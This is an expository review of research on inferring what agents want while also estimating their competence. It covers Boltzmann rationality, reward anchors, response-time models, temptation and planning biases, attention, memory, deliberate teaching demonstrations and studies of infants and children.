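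Whether the remaining uncertainty matters depends on what the observer wants to do. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across the reward functions that are still possible. If we have to book a seat and x lies between 0.48 and 0.69, booking the window loses at most about 0.03, while booking the aisle could lose 0.37. The evidence is therefore good enough for choosing the window, even though we can't be sure that it is the better seat. It is poor for estimating how much better the window is, because the safest estimate, 0.17, could be wrong by 0.20.

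### Anchors and new environments

Even an observer who knows β cannot determine the whole reward function from a series of choices, because reward shaping can change the rewards without changing the choices. Economists therefore fix the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002), Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved that the anchors' rewards determine all the others if the observer also knows the discount factor and the distribution of the noise.

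Kang restates the proof in three steps. It uses soft values, for which V(s) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q(s,a)) over all actions, and sets β to 1. Suppose the anchor action in state s has a reward of zero and the agent takes it with probability P(s). The Boltzmann rule then gives

V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − ln P(s),

where s′ is the state that follows the anchor action. The observer can solve these equations for V without knowing any other reward. The probabilities of the remaining actions then give their Q-values, and subtracting γE[V(s′)] from each of those gives the reward.

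John Rust's 1987 study of bus engines is the classic application, with replacing the engine as the anchor. In a much smaller version, an engine is either new or old, and a manager decides every year whether to keep it or replace it. Replacing it means starting the next year with a new one, and keeping it means having an old one. The manager replaces new engines 10% of the time and old ones 50% of the time, and γ is 0.9. If replacement has a reward of zero, then

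V(new) = 0.9 × V(new) − ln 0.1 = 23.03

V(old) = 0.9 × V(new) − ln 0.5 = 21.42.

Keeping a new engine has a Q-value of 23.03 + ln 0.9 = 22.92 and a reward of 22.92 − 0.9 × 21.42 = 3.65. The same calculation gives a reward of 1.45 for keeping an old engine.

Now suppose that replacing an old engine really has a reward of −1, because an old engine has less resale value than a new one. The same calculation gives 4.55 for keeping a new engine and 1.35 for keeping an old one. Both sets of rewards reproduce the manager's choices exactly, so we can't tell from the data which anchor is right. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" because a wrong anchor can lead to wrong predictions about new circumstances. They add that some predictions don't depend on the anchor, and economists have worked out which ones.

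Kang's convention that β is 1 fixes the scale of the rewards. If β were 0.5 instead, the rewards for keeping a new and an old engine would be 7.29 and 2.90. An anchor of zero doesn't fix the scale, because zero stays zero when we multiply all the rewards by the same number.

Watching the agent in another environment can replace the anchors. No number of walks in the original ring would rule out the shaped reward function, under which the walker likes stepping onto square C. But once the moving walkway is in place, a single clockwise start is about 28 times as likely if the walker only wants A as it is under the shaped reward function.

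Villin and colleagues use this idea to choose environments. For each environment, they calculate how sensitive the agent's policy is to a change in each part of the reward function. If the sensitivity is zero, as it is for shaping or for rewards in places the agent can't reach, more demonstrations in that environment won't help. Their method first tries each available environment in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then picks those most informative about what is still uncertain.

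However, no choice of environment determines the scale, and combining environments requires an assumption about β. Villin and colleagues assume β is the same in every environment, and if they assume the wrong value, their guarantees hold only with an additional error. A person may well choose more noisily in an unfamiliar building than at home. If she wants the same things in both places, the observer can estimate the ratio between her two β values, as with two people who want the same things.

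### Response times

A person's choices don't show how long she thought about them. Psychologists often describe the process with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for two options builds up until there is enough to decide. The evidence starts at zero and moves randomly up and down, with an average speed, or drift, of v towards the better option. The person chooses that option if the evidence reaches a, and the other option if it reaches −a. If the random movement has a variance of 1 per unit of time, then

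P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean time = (a/v) × tanh(av).

The first formula is the Boltzmann rule, with 2av in place of β times the gap. A higher boundary, a, makes the person more accurate because she waits for more evidence, but it also makes her slower. A faster drift makes her more accurate and quicker. Two people can therefore make the same choices in different times:

| Boundary a | Drift v | Chooses the better option | Mean time |
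|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 |

To recover a and v, we score each choice as 1 for the better option and −1 for the other. The average score is tanh(av), which is 0.46 for both people, so av = 0.5. Dividing the average score by the mean time gives v/a, which is 0.5 for the slower person and 2 for the quicker one. We can then solve for a and v. In practice, the observer first has to subtract the time people spend seeing the options and pressing a button.

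*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this ratio to infer people's preferences from their answers to a series of questions. Response times help most when preferences are strong. With a boundary of 1, a person chooses the better option 99.8% of the time if the drift is 3 and 99.97% if it is 4. Twenty choices would almost certainly look the same in both cases, but the mean response time falls from 0.33 to 0.25. In simulations based on three datasets from real people, adding response times made learning preferences considerably faster than using choices alone.

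Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer need weaker assumptions in *Time Will Tell* (2021). They start from the problem that a person may usually choose an option that is worth less to him on average. Suppose Ben values the window seat 1 unit more than the aisle seat on 73% of days, and values the aisle seat 4 units more on the other 27%. He usually sits by the window, but the aisle seat is worth 0.35 units more to him on average. The Boltzmann rule excludes this case by assuming the noise is symmetrical.

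Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer assume instead that people decide faster when the difference in value is larger. They prove that Ben prefers the window on average if, at every moment after he is asked, he is at least as likely to have already chosen the window as the aisle. In the example he fails this test, because on the days when he wants the aisle he wants it strongly and decides quickly. The result holds for any shape of noise, but only if he picks whatever he values more at the time, so it can't rule out an agent that systematically chooses what it likes least.

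Even the full drift-diffusion model doesn't separate reward from every kind of competence. The drift depends on how much better one option is and on how efficiently the person processes what she sees. If v = k × gap, where k is her efficiency, then β is 2ak. Response times let the observer estimate the boundary a, which measures her caution, but they don't separate k from the gap, because only the product of the two can be estimated. A drift of 1 could come from a quick thinker who cares a little or a slow one who cares a lot. If k is the same in all her choices, the observer can compare how strongly she wants different things, but comparing her wants with someone else's requires an assumption about both people's efficiency.

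The same limit applies to someone who chooses each option about half the time. Response times can show whether she is careless or indifferent. If she hardly looks at the options, her boundary is low and she answers almost at once. With a boundary of 0.1 and a drift of 1, she picks the better option 55% of the time, in a mean time of 0.01. If she is indifferent, her drift is zero, and with a boundary of 1 her mean time is 1. But her drift is also zero if she cares a great deal and can't tell which option is better, so response times can't distinguish this case from indifference.

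### Predicting behaviour in new environments

An observer who knew an agent's rewards and could rely on its competence might still be unable to predict its next action. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI system that always takes the action it expects to be best. The observer can see the system's utility (the reward it is maximising), and the system has true beliefs about what its actions do in the environment where it was observed. But the observer can't see the system's world model, which includes its beliefs about situations that haven't arisen yet.

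Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Of every five patients, two have healthy blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for both of them, and treatment 0 works for one. Among the other three, each treatment works for one. The AI knows all this and prefers treatment 1. Someone then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug that gives them all healthy blood pressure.

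The data don't show how the three patients with unhealthy blood pressure would respond to either treatment if the drug corrected it. Treatment 1 might work for none of them or all of them, so its overall success rate lies between 40% and 100%. For treatment 0, the range is 20% to 80%. The AI could therefore believe that treatment 1 is better by as much as 80 percentage points or worse by as much as 40, and both beliefs fit everything it has done. Its behaviour rules out some beliefs, but it could still choose either treatment. If the observer also had to infer what the AI wants and how reliably it chooses, the range of possible behaviour would stay the same or widen.

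Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out an action after a change of this kind. In the simplest case, another action has to be better even if everything unobserved is as bad as possible for it and as good as possible for the action being ruled out. Ruling out an action is easier when the new condition was already common. Suppose four patients in five had healthy blood pressure, and treatment 1 worked for three of those four while treatment 0 worked for one. With the drug, treatment 1 would work for 60% to 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20% to 40%. A competent AI that wanted its patients to recover would choose treatment 1, whatever it believed about the fifth patient.

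## What if the agent's mistakes are systematic?

The Boltzmann rule treats every mistake as an independent random error. But someone who can't resist doughnuts buys one each time she passes the shop, and someone who has forgotten where he left his phone keeps looking in the wrong rooms. These errors repeat because their causes persist, so no value of β describes them.

Suppose Alice would rather eat at a vegetarian café, but buys doughnuts five days in a row because the shop is on her way. If her preferred lunch is worth 1 unit more to her than the other and β is 2, she is exp(2) ≈ 7.4 times as likely to buy doughnuts on a given day if she prefers them as she is if she prefers the café. An observer who assumes independent noise multiplies the five factors together, which raises the odds of the wrong preference by a factor of about 22,000. But if Alice gives in whenever she passes the shop,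 she will almost certainly buy doughnuts every day even though she prefers the café, so five lunches are no better evidence against that preference than one.

Estimating β doesn't solve the problem. If the observer starts out thinking that β is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3, and that either lunch is equally likely to be Alice's favourite, then after the five days the observer will be 99% sure that she prefers doughnuts and 89% sure that her β is 3. With a low β, her mistakes would probably be scattered, but they all go the same way, so it looks as if she likes doughnuts and chooses carefully.

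### The café and the doughnut shop

The café example comes from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015), which replaced some of the noise with a specific bias. Its agents discount the future hyperbolically, so a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k is the strength of the bias. Someone who discounts like this may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day comes, prefer $100 that day to $110 the next.

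To see how this works on a walk, suppose lunch at the café is worth 19 to Alice, doughnuts are worth 10, and k is 1. The café is eight steps away. One doughnut shop is five steps away in another direction, and a second branch stands beside the route to the café, six steps from the start. Her discounted values change as she walks:

| Where Alice is | Nearest doughnuts | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.67 | 2.11 |
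| Two steps from the second branch | 3.33 | 3.80 |
| One step from the second branch | 5.00 | 4.75 |

She sets out for the café and ends up eating doughnuts. Evans and colleagues call her Naive because she plans as if her later self will weigh the options as she does now. A Sophisticated agent, Beth, has the same wants and the same bias but predicts that she will give in, so she takes a ten-step route that avoids the second branch. By this route the café is worth 19/11, or about 1.73, to her at the start, which is still more than the nearer doughnuts.

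Each step carries a penalty of 1. An observer who models Alice's mistakes only as random noise must find a mistake in her path. If she wanted the café, turning in at the doughnut shop lost her 7 units, after allowing for the two steps it saved. If she wanted doughnuts, she walked one step further than necessary. The second mistake is much smaller, so the observer concludes she wanted doughnuts.

An observer who allows for discounting can also explain Alice's behaviour by supposing that she values the café somewhat more than doughnuts. If k is 1 and doughnuts are worth 10, the café must be worth between 15 and 20. If it were worth less, she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past the second one. An observer who knows k therefore learns more from Alice's lapse than from a perfectly rational choice, which could show only which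 lunch she prefers.

The observer rarely knows k. If k is 3, the café could be worth anything from 15.6 to 25, so a stronger preference can offset a stronger temptation. Evans and colleagues therefore use a program that jointly estimates the agent's utilities, its beliefs about which restaurants are open, its type (Naive, Sophisticated or without discounting), k and β. When the agent knew which restaurants were open and took a path like Alice's, they inferred that it was either Naive or very noisy. This is full joint inference of reward and competence, but it covers only the biases on the list.

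The two kinds of model can even lead to different conclusions about what a person prefers. In another example, the agent eats doughnuts on two walks, and on a third takes Beth's longer route and eats at the café. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. The full model assigns a 59% probability to the agent preferring the café, and a higher one if the prior probability of high noise is lower.

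Evans and colleagues asked 50 people about the same three walks, and 54% said the agent preferred the café. They describe this as a majority, but their margin of error is 7 percentage points, so an even split is also possible. If each person chose one restaurant, the margin should be about twice as wide. The result still shows that people don't just count lunches, because far more of them would have chosen doughnuts if they did.

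In two other experiments, people explained a single walk. In one, 120 people had already seen the agent go to the café twice. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it. In the other, 71 people knew nothing about the agent and wrote their own explanations. These more often involved false beliefs or ordinary tastes, for example that Alice didn't know the nearer shop was open, or that Beth was on her way to a noodle shop and found it closed. The program's three best explanations were the same as people's. It also rated temptation below the others, because temptation explains these walks only if the café's value falls within a narrow range.

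As in the maze experiments, agreement with people doesn't prove that the inferences are right. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as one of two priorities for further work.

### Agents that plan a little at a time

Alice weighs outcomes badly, but she works out her whole route before she sets off. Real people often plan a few steps, act, and then think again. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model such agents in mazes where coloured gems lie behind locked doors and each key works only once. In one maze, an agent uses its first key on a door that leads towards the blue gem, then reaches a second locked door. It needed to collect two other keys before using the first one, and now it can never reach the gem.

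An observer who assumes that agents plan all the way to the goal would take this as evidence against the blue gem. An observer who allows for short-sighted planning can see that the agent wanted it. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model, the agent behaves as follows:

1. When it has no plan, or finds itself somewhere its plan didn't foresee, it draws a random search budget, the number of states it will consider before it stops thinking. In their main tests, the budget averages 38 states.
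2. It searches for a route with a noisy version of A*, a standard planning algorithm. For each state s, it adds the number of steps needed to get there to a rough estimate of the steps remaining. If f(s) is the total, it explores s next with probability proportional to exp(−β × f(s)). This β measures noise in the agent's thinking, not in its actions, and is 10 in the main tests.
3. When the budget runs out, it adopts the route to the last state it chose, even if that is only part of the way to the goal.
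4. It follows this partial plan exactly, and then returns to the first step.

The observer can't calculate the probability of every plan an agent might have made, so it uses a particle filter, which represents its beliefs by a limited number of guesses called particles:

1. It creates a set of particles, each of which combines a possible goal with a plan for reaching it. In the main tests there are ten particles for each goal.
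2. After each observed move, it checks whether each particle's plan covers that moment. If the plan has run out, it extends it by running the agent's own planning procedure.
3. It gives more weight to particles whose plans match what the agent did.
4. If a few particles come to hold nearly all the weight, it replaces the poor ones with copies of the good ones. It can also try other goals near the agent's position, or replan from the point where a particle's plan went wrong.
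5. The probability of a goal is the share of the total weight held by particles with that goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), with two versions of Bayesian IRL that use the Boltzmann rule. Both Bayesian versions have to work out good actions throughout the environment for every goal. One samples states at random, and the other, the "oracle", is given in advance the states the agents will visit. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of a path, and its average computing time per move.

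| Task (number of goals) | SIPS | Random sampling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Spelling with blocks (5) | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacks on computer servers (20) | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

SIPS is much faster and more accurate than random sampling in the three larger tasks. But random sampling scored only 33% with three goals and 5% with twenty, the same as guessing, because it never finished working out the best actions there. Those comparisons show how much computation full planning takes, not that the Boltzmann rule describes the agents badly. The oracle uses the same rule and was more accurate than SIPS in all four tasks at this point, although nobody could use it on an agent whose path they hadn't seen yet. SIPS did better earlier on.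 Halfway through the gem paths, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 60% for the oracle.

The test also favoured SIPS, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues generated the flawed paths with the same model and settings that SIPS assumed. In a better test, with paths from five people, SIPS identified the right goal 79% of the time with gems and 73% with blocks, so it can work even when agents don't plan exactly as it assumes.

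The clearest evidence for the planning model comes from agents' mistakes. Eight people inferred the goals behind ten gem paths, six of which involved backtracking or failure. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with SIPS's inferences and at 0.51 with the oracle's. In one path, the agent takes a key, goes some way, and turns back for a second key that it needs for the blue gem. The oracle still favours the yellow gem, because under the Boltzmann rule an agent is quite likely to undo its last few steps by accident. SIPS switches to the blue gem, as people do.

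SIPS infers goals and the partial plans behind them, but not how capable a particular agent is. The researchers set the distribution of search budgets and the noise in advance, so the observer doesn't expect less foresight from an agent after seeing it repeatedly lock itself out.

### Slips, misspellings and bad plans

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two other kinds of mistake to the model of short-sighted planning. An agent may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" when it means "pear", or it may slip and carry out an action it didn't plan. At each moment, the agent has a small fixed probability of making each mistake.

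The three kinds of mistake produce different behaviour. Someone who steps out of the front door and immediately turns back for her keys may have made a slip. If she walks all the way to the bus stop first, a bad plan is more likely. In a model with a single β, the long walk can only be a series of unrelated errors, whereas in the planning model it follows from one failure to think ahead.

In the first experiment, 18 people watched 16 paths through the gem mazes. In the second, 27 people each watched ten of 16 sequences in which an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Participants chose the most likely goal at several points in each sequence. The full model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.87 for the gems and 0.86 for the blocks. The correlations were lower for the Boltzmann model and for every version of the full model with one kind of mistake removed.

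When the agent spelled "paer", people recognised "pear" as soon as all four letters were in the stack. The Boltzmann model rated "reap" more likely, because it takes fewer moves to reach from there. In a maze, an agent used up a key and could no longer get to the red gem. People became confident that it wanted the red gem just as the Boltzmann model was raising its estimate for the yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach.

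When the agents in the mazes only made slips, models with just action noise fitted people's answers slightly better than the full model did. The Boltzmann model also did well when agents made bad plans with the blocks, probably because they corrected those plans within one or two moves. Independent noise is a reasonable substitute for a systematic mistake that ends quickly.

Alanqary and colleagues also asked participants, after each of their last two sequences, whether the agent had made a mistake. When there was no mistake, everyone answered correctly. When there was one, 81% noticed it in the mazes and 70% in the blocks task. But participants in the blocks task identified slips as slips only 20% of the time. They seem able to infer the goal behind a mistake without knowing what kind of mistake it was.

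As in the earlier studies of goal inference, the researchers chose each model's settings to match people's answers, not to measure each agent's skill.

### Measuring how far someone searches

To measure how far ahead an agent plans, an observer has to treat the planning depth as unknown. The observer can then estimate it from the agent's choices at different distances from the goal. The short-sighted walker in the ring sets off in a random direction when its goal is three steps away, but always turns the right way when the goal is two steps away. A search limit of two steps fits both results, while no single β does.

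Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, turn this into a general method. They assume that an agent draws a search budget b each time it acts, and that people or groups differ in which budgets they tend to draw. The probability of an action is then

P(a|s) = Σ P(b) × P(a|s,R,b),

where the sum runs over the possible budgets. The method looks for the reward function and the budget probabilities that together make the observed actions most likely. This would take a long time if the observer had to plan separately for every budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid the problem by using planning algorithms that improve their answer step by step. A search 20 steps deep passes through every shallower search on the way, so the observer gets their answers too.

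Jacob and colleagues tested joint inference on five simulated agents in a maze with five exits of unknown value. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method recovered these depths almost perfectly, while a Boltzmann model estimated much the same β for all five agents. The method also predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the method's less accurate estimates of the rewards. So an observer can have the right kind of planner and a nearly perfect estimate of its foresight and still be uncertain about what the agent wants.

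Their other two tests used people but didn't infer rewards. In chess, they assumed that everyone wants to win, learned how to evaluate positions from about 6 million moves, and then estimated the budgets from another 75,000. The estimates were larger for players with higher ratings, for games against stronger opponents and for games with more time per move, which is good evidence that the budget measures something real. However, they used the same evaluation of positions for every player, so they might also have estimated a larger budget for a player who judged positions better but searched no further. Grouping players by rating improved prediction only slightly, from 43.6% of moves with one budget for everyone to 44.2%.

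In the remaining test, one player described a colour so that another could pick it out from three. A literal speaker, with a budget of zero, just names the colour, while one with a larger budget also considers how the listener might misunderstand. The method modelled the weakest pairs entirely as literal speakers and the stronger pairs as a mixture. Again, it did not predict the colours meaningfully better than simpler models did, which shows that two models can predict equally well and still differ in how useful their estimates of competence are.

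### False beliefs, narrow attention and poor memory

An agent that searches thoroughly will still go wrong if it misunderstands what its actions do. Suppose someone steers a wheelchair with two unmarked buttons and presses the one on the right. She may want to turn right, or she may want to turn left and think the buttons are the other way round. An observer who has asked her to turn left can infer her belief from the press, and one who already knows what she believes about the buttons can infer where she wants to go. An observer who knows neither can't work out both from the first press alone. What she does next gives some further evidence, because someone who has just gone the wrong way is likely to try the other button.

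Beliefs of this kind are about dynamics, unlike the food-truck student's beliefs about where things are. Alanqary and colleagues mention mistaken beliefs about dynamics among the errors their model leaves out, and cite a 2018 paper by Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine on how to infer them from behaviour.

A person may also know how everything works but not think about all of it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) describes a driver who plans using only some of the objects on the road. Each object the driver attends to adds a penalty of 1, and the driver tends to choose the set of objects that leads to the best result after these penalties. Habit also affects the choice. For example, someone who learned to drive in southern California may tend to overlook ice.

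The observer in this model knows what the driver wants and infers only the biases. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers on a grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and watched each of them 125 times. They estimated the biases about ice and cones well, but not the one about parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so bad that drivers nearly always attend to one in their way, whatever their habits, so the bias seldom affects their behaviour and is hard to infer from it.

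They then tried to explain one inattentive driver with ordinary IRL. The observer kept the true rewards but could add a liking for ice and adjust the discount factor, the rate of random actions and β. The best-fitting model was much noisier than the real driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The real driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, while the model mostly avoided the second. A more flexible reward function might have done better, since the Boltzmann rule can reproduce almost any policy. But it would still miss that the driver chooses at the start of a trip what to notice and then ignores the same objects until the end, because under the Boltzmann rule, the choice at each step is independent.

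The method also recovered three attentional biases from 215 simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes, using about 12 minutes of driving from each. Banerjee and colleagues have not yet tried it on human drivers, and they leave the task of jointly inferring rewards and biases to later work.

Poor memory can also cause repeated mistakes. In *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025), a simulated agent sees an object in one room and has to go to the matching end of a corridor. At each step it may forget what it saw, and the observer doesn't know how likely this is. The agent plans well given its poor memory. When the chance of forgetting is 40%, it spends longer looking at the object, and when the chance is 70%, it sometimes goes back to check. With no memory at all, it picks an end at random without looking at the object.

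The return trip is sensible for someone this forgetful, but a noise model would count it as a mistake. The observer uses a particle filter to track both the chance of forgetting and what the agent currently remembers. After 45 steps, its average error was 90% lower than after the first step. Early on, the observer could have trouble distinguishing a 40% chance of forgetting from a 60% chance, because both lead to similar behaviour.

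Zhu and colleagues also gave these estimates to an artificial assistant. The assistant learned to leave agents with good memories alone, to remind moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and to tell the most forgetful ones directly where to go. But the assistant and the observer knew what the agent wanted. If they hadn't, an agent with no memory would have looked just like one that didn't care which end it reached. All the tests were simulations, so they show that the method can recover the kind of forgetting it assumes, but they don't show whether people forget in this way.

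### A detour that is meant to be seen

Some apparent mistakes are deliberate messages. A cook teaching someone to handle raw chicken may wash her hands far more thoroughly than she would alone. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2016) describes a demonstrator who chooses a path based on what an observer will learn from it.

The model has three stages. Someone who is only doing the task follows the Boltzmann rule. An observer who sees the path uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function. A teacher anticipates this inference, and chooses a path with

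P(path | R) ∝ P(observer infers R | path)^α,

where a higher α means that the teacher more reliably chooses the clearest path.

Suppose a café is two blocks north and two blocks east of a walker, and a shop is two blocks east. If the walker wants the café, they can start north or east without lengthening the trip, but if they want the shop, starting north wastes two steps. If β is 2 and the observer considers only these two goals and these two first steps, a step north gives the café a probability of 97%, while a step east gives it only 34%. Someone who is just going to the café starts north half the time. A teacher with an α of 1 does so 74% of the time, and one with an α of 2 does so 89% of the time.

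Both routes to the café are equally short, but teachers may also take longer ones. The formula doesn't penalize length, so an extra loop is worthwhile if it makes the goal clearer.

Ho and colleagues tested this with people on small grids. In the first experiment, 59 people either moved to a goal or showed a partner where it was. For each of two goals, those showing a partner chose the clearer approach an average of 1.8 times out of three, compared with 1.1 for those just moving to the goal. For the third goal, those showing a partner also tended to swerve, which the model had not predicted.

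In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid where some tile colours were dangerous and others safe. People doing the task went straight to the end. Those showing it wandered across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. A standard IRL algorithm learned the rewards better from these paths than from the efficient ones, even though it had no model of teaching.

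An observer who also wanted to estimate competence could be badly misled. As with the detour to the letterbox, the observer would have to lower β or decide that the teacher enjoys orange tiles. But the teacher is indifferent between safe colours and has chosen every step with care. Ho and colleagues' model, which doesn't estimate the teacher's competence, explains the extra steps by adding another goal, to be understood. The observer has to know or infer that the teacher has this goal.

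### What the extra structure costs

Replacing a single β with a detailed planner makes the observer's calculations much longer. The observer has to work out how the agent would behave under every combination of unknowns, and each extra unknown multiplies the number of combinations, just as extra rewards do. Attention adds combinations especially quickly. A driver in a scene with 15 vehicles might notice any of 32,768 sets of vehicles, so Banerjee and colleagues allowed their drivers in real traffic scenes to notice only one vehicle at a time. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of 11 levels of forgetting, and would have needed 110 policies if they had also considered ten reward functions.

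More detailed descriptions of what people want increase the computation further. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) describes a robot that watches someone do a household task and infers a short computer program for what the person was trying to achieve, such as putting the utensils in a pot in order of size. The model allows for noise in both the person's strategy and the movements that carry it out. There are infinitely many possible programs, and calculating how well even one of them explains a demonstration would mean solving many planning problems. The robot therefore uses a vision-language model to suggest programs and a faster approximation to score them. This improved its success on new tasks by 34 percentage points after one demonstration, compared with methods that used a vision-language model without this kind of inference. Many programs also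 fit the same demonstration, so the robot needs a prior to choose between them.

Allowing for more kinds of mistake also creates more ambiguity. When noise was the only explanation for an error, Alice was either a careless café-goer or a doughnut lover who had walked a step too far. Now she might have been tempted, been unaware of the nearer shop, or planned only as far as the second one. An observer can even explain away any apparent want by inventing a bias that hides the opposite one, and having a program learn the planner from data doesn't by itself prevent this.

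Assuming a specific bias lets us predict when the mistakes will stop. If the branch on Alice's route closes and she knows it, she will go on to the café if temptation was the cause, but to the nearer shop if she simply likes doughnuts. If she never knew about the nearer shop, showing her a map should change where she goes. A lower β predicts only more mistakes, in no particular direction.

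## Do people judge competence as well as goals?

People often judge how able others are, and even toddlers do it. It is harder to show that people infer ability and desire together, as the joint models do. In the 2009 maze experiments, nobody asked observers how well the aliens were moving. In most studies where observers judge ability, the agent's goal is obvious or stated, so they only have to estimate ability.

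### What infants expect

Gergely and Csibra's jumping-circle experiment suggested that infants expect agents to act efficiently, but infants might just expect agents to move in straight lines. Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, tested this possibility with 60 infants, 20 in each of three experiments.

In the first experiment, a red ball with a face moved towards a blue cone, and when a barrier fell in its way, the ball jumped over it. The ball jumped higher over higher barriers, and infants watched until they lost interest. Then came a much lower barrier, 1 unit high. The ball sometimes made a new, low jump of 4.5 units and sometimes repeated a familiar jump of 9.5 units. Both paths were curved, but infants looked at the high jump for an average of 16.2 seconds and at the low one for 11.4. In the second experiment, the barriers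 fell beyond the cone, so none of the jumps served any purpose. Infants now looked at the high jump for 11.2 seconds and the low one for 12.8, which was not a significant difference, so they don't simply prefer to watch high jumps.

The third experiment is the most relevant to competence. Infants first watched the pointless jumps from the second experiment, then saw a low barrier block the ball's path for the first time. They still looked longer at the high jump, for 12.5 seconds compared with 10.2. Liu and Spelke conclude that infants expect an agent in a new situation to take the path that requires the least effort, even if it has never moved efficiently before.

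This is an assumption about agents in general, not a judgment about a particular one. If infants had kept a separate estimate of the ball's competence, the pointless jumps should have lowered that estimate, and another wasteful jump should have surprised them less. The gap in looking times was smaller than in the first experiment (2.3 seconds, down from 4.9), but the change was not statistically significant, and a study of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. The infants may also have thought that the ball enjoyed jumping, in which case its jumps were not a sign of incompetence.

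Liu and Spelke add that infants may be sensitive only to the length or indirectness of a path. The experiments don't show that infants consider how much effort a movement takes or how hard it is to plan.

Older infants can apply a related distinction to themselves. StatsChat's *Posts from June 2011* (2011) describes a study in *Science* in which 16-month-olds used statistical evidence to tell whether a toy had failed to work because of their own mistake or because of something beyond their control.

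### Wanting and being able

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose a theory of how people use ability to interpret behaviour. According to this theory, observers assume that others choose the plan with the greatest reward after subtracting its costs:

U(plan) = R(outcome) − Σ C(action),

where the sum runs over the actions in the plan. An agent does nothing if every plan has a negative total. The theory allows for errors by applying the Boltzmann rule to U(plan), and observers use Bayes' rule to infer the rewards and costs together.

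Competence here means a low cost of acting. Earlier formulas in this literature usually put that cost inside the reward function. Separating cost from reward lets costs differ between people. Everyone finds a long walk harder than a short one, but some people find all walking hard.

A child who leaves a toy on a high shelf may not want it, or may not be able to reach it easily. Suppose the toy is worth 6 to a child who wants it and 0 to one who doesn't. On the same scale, fetching it from the shelf takes 2 units of effort for a good climber and 10 for a poor one, while picking it up from the floor takes 1 for either. The observer assumes β is 2 and starts by giving the four combinations of desire and ability equal probability. The table shows how the estimates change if the observer also sees what the child does when the toy is on the floor.

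| What the child does | Wants the toy | Is a poor climber |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it on the shelf | 34% | 67% |
| Leaves it on the shelf and on the floor | practically 0% | 50% |
| Leaves it on the shelf but takes it from the floor | 81% | 91% |

The first observation, that the child left the toy on the shelf, rules out only the possibility that she wants it and climbs well. If she then ignores the toy on the floor, she almost certainly doesn't want it. That explains why she left it on the shelf, so the estimated chance that she climbs well returns to 50%. If she takes the toy from the floor, she probably wants it, and her failure to fetch it from the shelf becomes strong evidence that she climbs badly.

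In general, refusing to do something is good evidence of a low reward only if it is easy to do. Similarly, giving up something valuable is good evidence of a high cost.

Five-year-olds can infer both what an agent prefers and what it is able to do. In one experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe, a puppet chose crackers when crackers and cookies were equally far away, but cookies when the cookies were closer. Children said that the puppet preferred crackers, even though it had chosen each treat once. In another experiment, one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and a second liked both equally. Both puppets took cookies from a low box rather than crackers from a high one. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

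Suppose the first puppet values crackers at 10 and cookies at 4, and reaching the low box takes effort equal to 1 on the same scale. Choosing the cookies gives it a net value of 3, so it would have climbed for the crackers unless climbing took more than 7 in effort. If the second puppet values both treats at 4, its choice shows only that reaching the high box takes more than 1 in effort. The same action is therefore much stronger evidence of inability in the first puppet.

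Children also judge whether an agent has true beliefs about its options, which is one kind of competence. Four-year-olds saw two puppets each choose a rambutan over an African cucumber. One puppet then said "yuck", and the children judged that it had never seen the fruits before. When told instead which puppet knew the fruits, the children could guess which one would say "yuck".

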